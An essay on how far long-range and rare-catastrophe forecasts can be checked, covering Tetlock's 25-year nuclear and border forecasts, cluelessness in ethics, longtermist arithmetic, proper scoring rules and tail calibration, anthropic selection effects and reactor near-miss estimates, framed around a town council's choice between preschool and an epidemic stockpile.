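Some long-range forecasts are precise enough to grade. Anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 doesn't specify how accurate they had to be. Even a precise forecast is hard to grade if nobody kept the right records. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers Muehlhauser commissioned to check this found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to partly guess.

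Few of the forecasters stated a probability, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser also rarely found a baseline, such as an extrapolation of the existing trend, to show how hard the questions were.

The grading itself can go wrong. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. The commissioned study marked this seemingly close forecast wrong because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

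Better records exist for shorter periods. In Tetlock's research, expert accuracy started low and declined fairly gently as forecasts got longer. According to figures Muehlhauser looked up, the experts' probabilities missed the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 for longer ones, mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Tetlock has written that accuracy declined toward chance five years out, and people often cite this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless, but these figures show a smaller decline.

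### A test over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked some people to forecast much further ahead, over 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reported the results in 2024, after the last of these forecasts had come due.

In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one verifiable test explosion supported it. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether part of a country would secede or a border would move. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 described themselves as specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. Nine of the 34 were specialists in borders and secession. The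 others were well-educated generalists.

India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, used the area under a curve to measure how well the forecasters separated the cases where something happened from the rest. If a government had acted whenever the specialists' five-year nuclear forecasts reached a threshold of 30%, it would have caught 82% of the cases where a country went nuclear and raised a false alarm in 4% of the cases where none did. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. Plotting the share caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the curve. The area under it is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

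The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went nuclear is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about one that didn't, with a tie counting as half.

On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Their five-year scores were 0.98 and 0.93, so the specialists lost almost nothing with distance. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25, and specialists had no advantage. The average 25-year forecasts and Brier scores show the same pattern:

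| 25-year questions | Average forecast where it happened | Average forecast where it didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Borders, specialists | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders, generalists | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |

Someone who knew how often these events would occur, and gave that frequency as their forecast every time, would have scored 0.10 on nuclear weapons and 0.17 on borders. All four groups beat these scores, although no forecaster in 1988 or 1997 could have known the frequencies.

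The Brier scores are a useful check because the area under the curve depends only on the order of the forecasts. An adviser who halved all her probabilities would get the same area, but the halving would be a serious flaw for the council, which needs to know whether the chance of an epidemic is above 2%, not just how it ranks against the chances of other events.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders because it helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone knows them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists can look for these. Borders move for many reasons that differ from place to place, and few people know the politics of Sri Lanka, Canada and Nigeria equally well. The nuclear specialists also worried less about countries that had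 the means and an obvious motive but held back. On average, they gave Saudi Arabia a 6% chance and Taiwan 1%, while the generalists gave them 14% and 7%.

### How far to trust the result

Tetlock and colleagues call their own evidence wobbly. They chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and from a placid period of history. Few people expected forecasters to show skill at 25 years, so the questions were a minor part of a larger project. Forecasters had only about a minute per country.

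The sample is also smaller than it looks. The nuclear comparison covers 126 combinations of country, year and horizon, but the horizons overlap and most of the countries appear in both years. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, ever acquired nuclear weapons, so the 0.97 depends heavily on them. Tetlock and colleagues think that if every question had been as hard as the one about Iran, expertise would have been worth almost nothing. The curves they fitted to the scores suggest that nuclear specialists would still easily beat a forecast of 50% after 100 years, while border forecasters would do no better than that after about 50 years. The curves are weak evidence about forecasts 100 years ahead, because they were fitted to only three horizons, the longest of which was 25 years.

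The forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10%. Anyone whose estimate was below 5% had to round down to zero, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Forecasters with estimates of 1% and 4% would both have answered 0%, even though the council should choose preschool at 1% and the stockpile at 4%.

The study also tested whether people compound risk over time, so that a constant 20% chance per five years becomes 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25. The forecasters' answers differed from this rule by an average of 8 percentage points, and from simple addition by 10. But most of those whose first forecast was 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than the rule implies. Nuclear specialists came closest to the rule, though a regression across both topics found no significant effect of expertise. The rule assumes constant risk, so a forecaster who expects tensions to ease can reasonably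 depart from it. An adviser who has no such reason but stays too close to her five-year estimate will understate the 20-year risk, even if that estimate is right.

### Rescoring against what nearly happened

Because the original scores compared forecasts only with what actually happened, Tetlock and colleagues rescored them as if certain near misses had happened. This tested the close-call defence, in which experts say that a failed prediction almost came true.

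The researchers asked colleagues which countries could plausibly have ended up with a different nuclear status, and only Iran stood out. When they counted Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, the specialists' lead grew slightly, because the specialists had given Iran an average probability of 52% and the generalists 46%. When they imagined an arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead shrank but did not disappear. Imagining that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded made little difference to the comparison on borders.

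The ranking was different for forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years and an 11% chance within 25. The generalists gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got the better (lower) Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73.

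This reversal follows from arithmetic, since whoever gave an event the lower probability scores worse if it happens. The calculation doesn't measure how close the world came to war, but it shows that the specialists' reputation on this question depends on a counterfactual claim. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 5%, there would still have been about a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without one. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the true risk was that high or a billion times smaller.

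The forecasters' views of the past and future were closely related. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile counted more moments when the Cold War had nearly turned nuclear, and they also gave higher chances of nuclear war over the following century. Trusting the specialists more wouldn't settle the longer-range question, because they put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40% and the generalists put it at 42%.

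### The cluelessness argument

Someone in 1988 could at least ask whether Pakistan would test a bomb. Most of an act's distant effects are ones that nobody has thought to ask about. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this undermines consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone determine whether it is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the start of his argument, and *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares his paper's title, summarises the rest. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

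1. Acts that affect who comes to exist usually have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many morally important acts affect who comes to exist, and a great many trivial acts help to cause acts that do.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of many acts are a tiny part of all their consequences.
4. If consequentialism is true, all of an act's consequences count.
5. So we have no idea which acts consequentialism favours.
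6. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide us, so consequentialism is not adequate.

Greaves's *Cluelessness* illustrates the second premise with the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the help.

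The Forum post rejects the sixth step, arguing that what matters doesn't depend on whether we can track it. A famine in 2150 would be bad even if nobody can know which acts today would cause it. This argument may save consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help an adviser who has to recommend something. Rejecting consequentialism wouldn't solve her problem either, since, as Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

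### Do the unforeseen effects cancel out?

One reply, held by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, is that effects die away like ripples on a pond. G. E. Moore had suggested something similar in 1903. The old lady's case is a problem for this reply, because the differences between two children's lives are larger than the benefit of one safe crossing, and those differences lead to more in every later generation.

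Another reply is that the good and bad surprises cancel out. Greaves answers this with the theory of random walks. Suppose an act has a direct benefit of 1 unit and 10,000 unforeseen effects, each of which independently adds or subtracts 1 unit with equal probability. On average, the unforeseen effects add up to a net gain or loss of about 80 units. That is less than 1% of 10,000, so they do largely cancel, but it is still about 80 times the direct benefit. The act therefore has just under a 50% chance of being harmful overall.

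Later effects are less likely to outweigh a large direct benefit. If the act did 1,000 units of good, the 10,000 effects would almost never reverse the verdict. Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, similarly argues that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even when long-run estimates vary enormously. But with 100 million such effects, the typical net total is about 8,000 units, which could easily outweigh even the 1,000-unit benefit.

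Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. She thinks an adviser can accept this, because advice should depend on expected value. In the example, each unforeseen effect has an expected value of zero, so the act's expected value is its direct benefit of 1 unit, even though the unforeseen effects almost certainly won't cancel out.

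This reply works only if the probabilities are equal. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, which assigns two possibilities the same probability if the evidence favours neither. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen, the principle gives a one in two chance that the book is red if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but a one in ten chance if you list ten colours. Greaves replies that a restricted version is enough. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves calls cases with this symmetry simple cluelessness and thinks they are harmless.

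But the symmetry has to be almost perfect. If each of the 10,000 effects had a 49.99% chance of being good rather than 50%, their combined expected value would be −2 units, and the act would be a mistake.

In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there is some specific reason to think one act's indirect effects will tend to be much better, some specific reason to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Charity evaluators mostly count the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through how many children parents later choose to have. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad, and the total effect on others may well be far larger than the benefit to the children saved. Foreign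 funding could also weaken the pressure on governments to provide good health care.

The principle of indifference doesn't apply here because the arguments that the world has too many people aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. Finding both sets inconclusive is no reason to put the probability at exactly 50%. Greaves tentatively suggests using a range of probabilities, which requires new decision rules. She also takes seriously the sceptical answer that a rational person simply settles on one probability and acts on it.

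Greaves has doubts about how much cluelessness matters. Choosing a degree, taking a job and having children all have the same structure, yet most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. In practice, the distinction affects what an adviser can honestly leave out. She can ignore the possibility that a preschool place leads to a dictator, but if she has real reasons to think that free places will change how many children families have, she can't assume that the effect is zero.

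### How fast influence fades

If an act's influence fades quickly enough, even enormous stakes in the distant future make little difference to its expected value. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney calculates how quickly the influence would have to fade. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.

He compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first, public health programmes, would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life. The second could slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, but later events could cancel this benefit. Humanity might survive the thousand years and then destroy itself, or it might die out and another civilisation might take its place. Let *r* be the yearly rate of such events. The chance that none has happened after *t*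 years is e^(−*rt*).

If people stay on Earth, and their civilisation produces *V* QALYs a year for as long as it lasts, adding up the expected benefit over all future years gives approximately

*p* × *V* ÷ *r*,

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival. Tarsney deliberately picks a very low value for *p*. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10^(−14). He sets *V* at 6 billion. The survival spending then produces 0.00012 ÷ *r* expected QALYs, and this exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012 a year. At that rate, the influence of the spending would take about 58 million years to fade by half.

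The threshold is much easier to meet if people eventually settle other stars, because the number of lives at stake then grows roughly with the cube of time. In Tarsney's version of that scenario, the survival spending is the better choice if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, equivalent to a half-life of about 5,100 years.

Other inputs matter just as much. If civilisation stays on Earth but *p* is one in ten billion and future civilisation produces 100 times as much value, the threshold rises to 0.006 a year, a half-life of only about 115 years. That is 500,000 times higher, and nobody can check either of the two changed assumptions.

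Tarsney averages over the uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is no higher than one in a million a year. This one-in-a-million combination alone makes the survival spending worth about 47 times as much as the health spending. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we simply maximise expected value, but he worries that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

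The same arithmetic applies to the council's much shorter horizon. Suppose preschool benefits each child by 0.05 units in the first year, and the benefit then fades at a constant rate. If it fades at 10% a year, the lifetime total is about 0.5 units, the figure the adviser used. At 5% a year the total is nearly 1 unit, and the break-even chance of an epidemic rises from 2% to almost 4%. After one year, the children would still have about 90% of the original benefit at the faster rate and 95% at the slower one, a difference that a study of a few hundred children could easily miss. After ten years they would have 37% or 61%, a difference that is much easier to detect, but the council will have spent the money by then.

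## Catastrophes too rare to score

The stockpile is the better choice if the chance of a severe epidemic is more than about 0.1% a year. Suppose the council finds no severe epidemic in 100 years of town records. That is evidence about the risk, but far weaker evidence than it seems.

### How much a quiet record proves

If the yearly chance is q and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

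q ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in n trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, n trials would pass without the event less than 5% of the time.

A century without an epidemic therefore shows only that the yearly chance is below about 3%. The chance over 20 years could still be as high as 45%, and the council needs to know whether it is above 2%, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about 0.1%. To show that the yearly chance is below 0.1%, the town would need about 3,000 years without an epidemic. The record would have to start around 1000 BC, and most of it would describe a world without air travel or vaccines. Pooling a century of records from 30 towns also gives 3,000 town-years, but epidemics spread between towns, so these count for far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

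Judging between two advisers takes less data if they disagree enough. Suppose one puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1% and the other at 0.1%. An epidemic is ten times as likely on the first figure, while a quiet year is only about 1.009 times as likely on the second (0.999 ÷ 0.99). Multiplying these factors over the years gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one figure fits the record than the other. At a ratio of 20, a councillor who began by trusting both figures equally would be about 95% confident in the one that fits better.

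With natural logarithms, the factors add up instead of multiplying. The target is ln 20, or 3.00. An epidemic moves the total by 2.30 towards the first adviser, and a quiet year moves it by 0.00905 towards the second. The average movement per year is:

- if 1% is true, 0.01 × 2.30 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.0141 towards the first adviser, so reaching 3.00 takes about 210 years
- if 0.1% is true, 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.30 ≈ 0.0067 towards the second, so it takes about 445 years

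The running total is also the difference between the two advisers' logarithmic scores, so scoring them would take just as long. Real records are less even than these averages. About 330 quiet years in a row would favour the second adviser, but a single epidemic would cancel about 250 of them.

These advisers differ by a factor of ten. If one said 0.15% a year and the other 0.05%, their estimates over 20 years would be about 3% and 1%, and they would disagree about whether to buy the stockpile. The same calculation would then give about 4,600 years if the higher figure is true and 6,600 years if the lower one is.

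### Grading forecasters only after a disaster

Most people look back at forecasts once something terrible has happened instead of keeping running totals. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for not warning the public. A court sentenced each of them to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. In 2015 Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official.

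Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use this case to introduce a general problem. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. An adviser who predicted an epidemic with 100% probability every year would get a perfect Brier score if only epidemic years were scored.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that nobody could. The "perfect" forecaster stated the knowable part. The "unconditional" forecaster always stated the long-run average, zero. The "extremist" always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table gives the average size of their errors.

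| Forecaster | All outcomes | Outcomes above 1.64 (about the top 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores worst across all outcomes but best when only the extreme ones are counted. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.1, usually mainly because the unknowable part was high. The knowable part averages only about 0.7, so the perfect forecast is about 1.4 too low, while the extremist's forecast of 3.2 is about 1.1 too high. When forecasters can know most of what will happen, the perfect forecaster scores best on the extreme outcomes too.

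A council can avoid the dilemma by choosing which forecasts to grade before it knows the outcomes, for example by grading every forecast above 5%. If it cares mostly about extremes, it can also use a weighted proper score. One such score is the sum, over all thresholds above 1.64, of the Brier score for the forecast that the outcome will fall below the threshold. It includes every case, so each false alarm worsens the extremist's score. The perfect forecaster gets 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

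The extremist again ranks last, but the other two are almost tied. In a further simulation, Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary logarithmic score detected a forecast with the wrong tail about as well as the weighted scores did. Weighted scores put more emphasis on extreme outcomes, but they don't increase the number of disasters available to learn from.

### Why no score settles the tail

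Suppose one forecaster's probabilities for the number of epidemic deaths worldwide are exactly right. A second forecaster copies them but adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a billion people. The addition raises expected deaths by 1,000 a year, which could change what a government should do. But in each year without such an epidemic, the second forecaster's logarithmic score is worse by only about 0.000001. It would take about 3 million such years to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the first forecaster.

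Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under every proper scoring rule, a forecast can have the wrong tail and still get an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. This holds for any true distribution, provided some other distribution has a heavier tail.

The proof blends the two distributions, giving the heavy-tailed one a small weight λ and the true one a weight of 1 − λ. However small λ is, the heavy tail dominates the blend far enough out, so the blend has the wrong tail. But because the score is proper, the blend's expected penalty exceeds the true distribution's by at most a fixed number times λ ÷ (1 − λ), which approaches zero as λ does.

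A wrong forecast never scores better than the truth on average, but it can lose by an arbitrarily small margin, so a good average score can't show that a forecaster has judged the tail correctly. Asking for a single number doesn't help if the number describes the very end of the tail, such as the largest possible loss. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function makes the true value of such a number the uniquely best answer. A council can score an adviser's estimate of a less extreme number, such as the annual death toll that a town exceeds in one year out of 100, if it has data from several hundred comparable years.

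Using many scoring rules at once is no escape either, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove. Their alternative is to check calibration in the tail directly. They choose a high threshold and ask two questions about the outcomes above it:

- Occurrence: do outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply?
- Severity: when they do, are they as far above it as the forecasts imply? If the forecasts give a 50% chance that rain above 15 mm will also be above 20 mm, this should happen about half the time.

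A forecaster is tail calibrated if their answers get closer and closer to correct as the threshold rises. Allen and colleagues tested this on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They corrected the raw forecasts using two curves with different tails. The lighter-tailed curve had an average score about 1% better, so anyone choosing by average score alone would have picked it, but it was badly unreliable for heavy rain. The heavier-tailed curve was broadly reliable in the tail, although a formal test found weak evidence that it was wrong about how often rain exceeds 15 mm.

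The highest threshold in this test, 15 mm, was only about the 99.5th percentile, so roughly 400 observations exceeded it. If an epidemic has a 0.1% chance of striking a town each year, collecting 400 such epidemics would take about 400,000 town-years. Hannaoui points out in *A Primer on Tail Calibration* that raising the threshold brings the test closer to the events that matter but leaves fewer observations.

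In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) use only the largest observations. They divide each one by a high threshold taken from the same data, then score how well each forecaster's tail fits the results. The impossibility result doesn't apply because they score the shape of the tail rather than the whole forecast, and the threshold rises as data accumulate.

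The shape is a number called the tail index, written γ. A loss above the threshold has a probability of approximately x^(−1/γ) of being more than x times the threshold, so a larger γ means a heavier tail. In simulations with a true index of 1, the method selected from 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, it did not reliably select the right value. With 100,000, it always selected the right value for one type of data, but for another it always did so only when it used a small fraction of the largest observations.

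When Bladt and Øhlenschlæger applied the method to 1,340 injury claims from car accidents, indices of 0.8 and 1 tied for first place. These indices imply very different expected losses. If the tail followed this formula for losses of any size, an index of 0.8 would mean an average loss of five times the threshold, whereas an index of 1 would mean an infinite average. The method's theory assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same heavy-tailed distribution, which is more plausible for car claims than for pandemics centuries apart.

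### When the calculation is likelier to be wrong than the disaster is to happen

Some disasters have never been observed, so their probability can only be calculated. An extreme example is the possibility that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Physicists have published no odds of this, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^(−40). The chance that such a calculation contains a mistake is much larger.

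Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about 1,000 times the reported figure. Lowering the reported figure further would barely change the total, because the added one in a million would remain.

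One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of how often flaws occur. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even though lives depend on correct drug doses, hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of them wrong.

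A calculation can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct, because the model leaves something out. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. The theory behind the model can also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, when nobody knew that radioactive decay helps keep it warm.

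Most flawed arguments that something is safe are probably about things that are safe anyway, so the chance of a flaw should not be treated as the chance of disaster. The floor depends on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. They calculate that if society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its defenders would have to believe the floor is below about 1.5 × 10^(−7). Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think that figure needs its own argument. A physicist might well have one, since a mistake in the published reasoning does not by itself create a mechanism for destroying the planet.

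Several independent arguments can justify a lower estimate of risk than one argument can. Ord and colleagues cite a 2008 safety analysis of the collider, in which Mangano and fellow physicist Steven Giddings argued that black holes would decay, that they would probably lose their electric charge only if they could also decay, and that any stable, neutral ones able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The danger is real only if all three arguments fail. If three unrelated arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion, but arguments that share assumptions about physics can fail together.

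Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong, a 10% chance that one in a million is the right figure still gives a total risk of about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's original estimate.

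An adviser to the town can use the formula with much less extreme probabilities. Suppose her model puts the 20-year chance of an epidemic at 0.01%, far below the 2% threshold, but she thinks the chance would be 10% if the model is badly wrong. If she gives that a 5% chance, the total is about 0.5%, and she should still recommend preschool. If she gives it a 20% chance, the total is just over 2% and the recommendation changes, even though almost all of that total comes from her distrust of her own model. For vastly larger harms, even a tiny probability added by possible model error can dominate the expected value, which some philosophers consider a reason not to let expected value decide.

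### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Physicists also argued that accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, many at much higher energies, and the Moon is still there. If each collision is a trial, this is a very long record without a catastrophe.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that Earth's long survival doesn't show that sterilising catastrophes are rare. If intelligent life takes about 4.6 billion years to appear, anyone who looks back will find that their planet has survived that long, even if such catastrophes happen to most planets every thousand years. The argument extends to large asteroids and supervolcanoes, which might or might not kill everyone. On worlds where they did, nobody is left to count them, so survivors elsewhere may find fewer in their own past than the true rate would suggest.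 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom call the unobservable histories the anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon*, which defends the idea, lists collider disasters, nuclear war and alien invasion among the risks that people may have underestimated because of it.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is only half of the calculation. In his example, each generation faces a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and every eruption has a known chance of ending life on Earth. Someone in a late generation wants to estimate P from the number of past eruptions.

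Suppose there have been ten eruptions in 100 generations, an observed rate of 10%, and each had a 50% chance of killing everyone. Surviving worlds tend to have had fewer eruptions than the true rate implies, because worlds with many eruptions are less likely to survive. A surviving world would typically show a 10% rate if the true rate was about 18%. Someone who considers only this effect will conclude that the record understates the danger, since the ten eruptions favour 18% over 10% by a factor of about 6.

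But survival is itself evidence. A world has about a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 generations if the true rate is 10%, and only about a 0.007% chance if it is 18%. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 80. Combining the two factors favours 10% by about 13 to 1. In general, the chance of getting k eruptions in n generations and surviving them all is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k),

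multiplied by a term for surviving k eruptions that doesn't depend on P. This is the formula for estimating the bias of a coin from its tosses, and it is highest when P equals the observed rate, k ÷ n.

Whether the two effects cancel depends on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom take the existence of observers as given and ask what else the record shows. Thomas compares this to studying diet by seeking out centenarians, none of whom will have died young of a heart attack, whatever they ate. But if a researcher had picked ten young people at random and all ten had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence about their diet. He thinks our position is like the second case, because nobody selected the Earth for study after checking that it had survived. Standard rules for updating on evidence support him, because they apply to the evidence people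 have, whether or not those people could have had different evidence.

If Thomas is right, the rule of three applies to human extinction. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below about one in 100,000. For accelerators, the dispute may not matter much. To avoid the selection problem, Tegmark and Bostrom based their estimate on when habitable planets form, and they still put the risk below 10^(−12) a year. Neither result applies to dangers that began recently, such as engineered pandemics, for which people mostly rely on forecasters' judgement. The town's epidemic would leave plenty of survivors to keep records, so the selection problem doesn't affect its archives.

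### Near misses and the reactor record

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

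Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they can provide evidence sooner. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance that each incident would have led to core damage, add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Ten incidents with a 1% chance each in 1,000 reactor-years would imply 0.1 expected accidents, or one per 10,000 reactor-years.

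The nuclear industry allows a rare comparison between this method, a calculated risk and what actually happened. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, analysed how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could cause a meltdown, and put the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1982 Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* used near misses and accidents from 1969 to 1979 instead. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the 1975 estimate.

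By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the calculated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, that implies about 0.7 meltdowns. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which melted five cores in total. The chance of three or more accidents at the calculated rate is about 4%. This suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors, but Rasmussen's team had studied American plants, and Chernobyl's design was very different. American reactors have had one such accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the calculated rate, the chance of at least one in that time is about one in five.

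The near-miss estimate erred in the other direction, at least as a forecast. Even its lower figure implies about seven meltdowns in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years that American plants have run since 1979, but they have had none since Three Mile Island. The estimate may always have been too high, or it may have been right and the reforms after Three Mile Island made the plants much safer. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many accidents there would have been without the reforms.

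Judging how serious a near miss was also requires a counterfactual. "The Davis-Besse leak had a 1% chance of melting the core" is a claim about what would have happened with slower operators or a hotter reactor, and nobody can score it. An expert who thinks nuclear power is safe may read the same incident as proof that the safeguards work. Counts of near misses can also mislead, because a plant with honest staff reports more of them and so looks more dangerous than one that hides them.

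### What lesser accidents say about worse ones

Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk model on smaller, more common disasters when it also predicts those. A model that predicts ordinary floods badly deserves little trust about thousand-year floods. Success with ordinary events is weaker evidence than failure, because the worst events may have different causes.

Driverless cars show that whether a safety claim can be scored depends on the severity of the event. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

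In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles of driving such comparisons need. They used the American rates of 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At those rates, human drivers would injure about 208 people and kill about three over 270 million miles. Chance typically moves a count of 208 by about 14, so a true reduction of 82%, to about 37, would be unmistakable.

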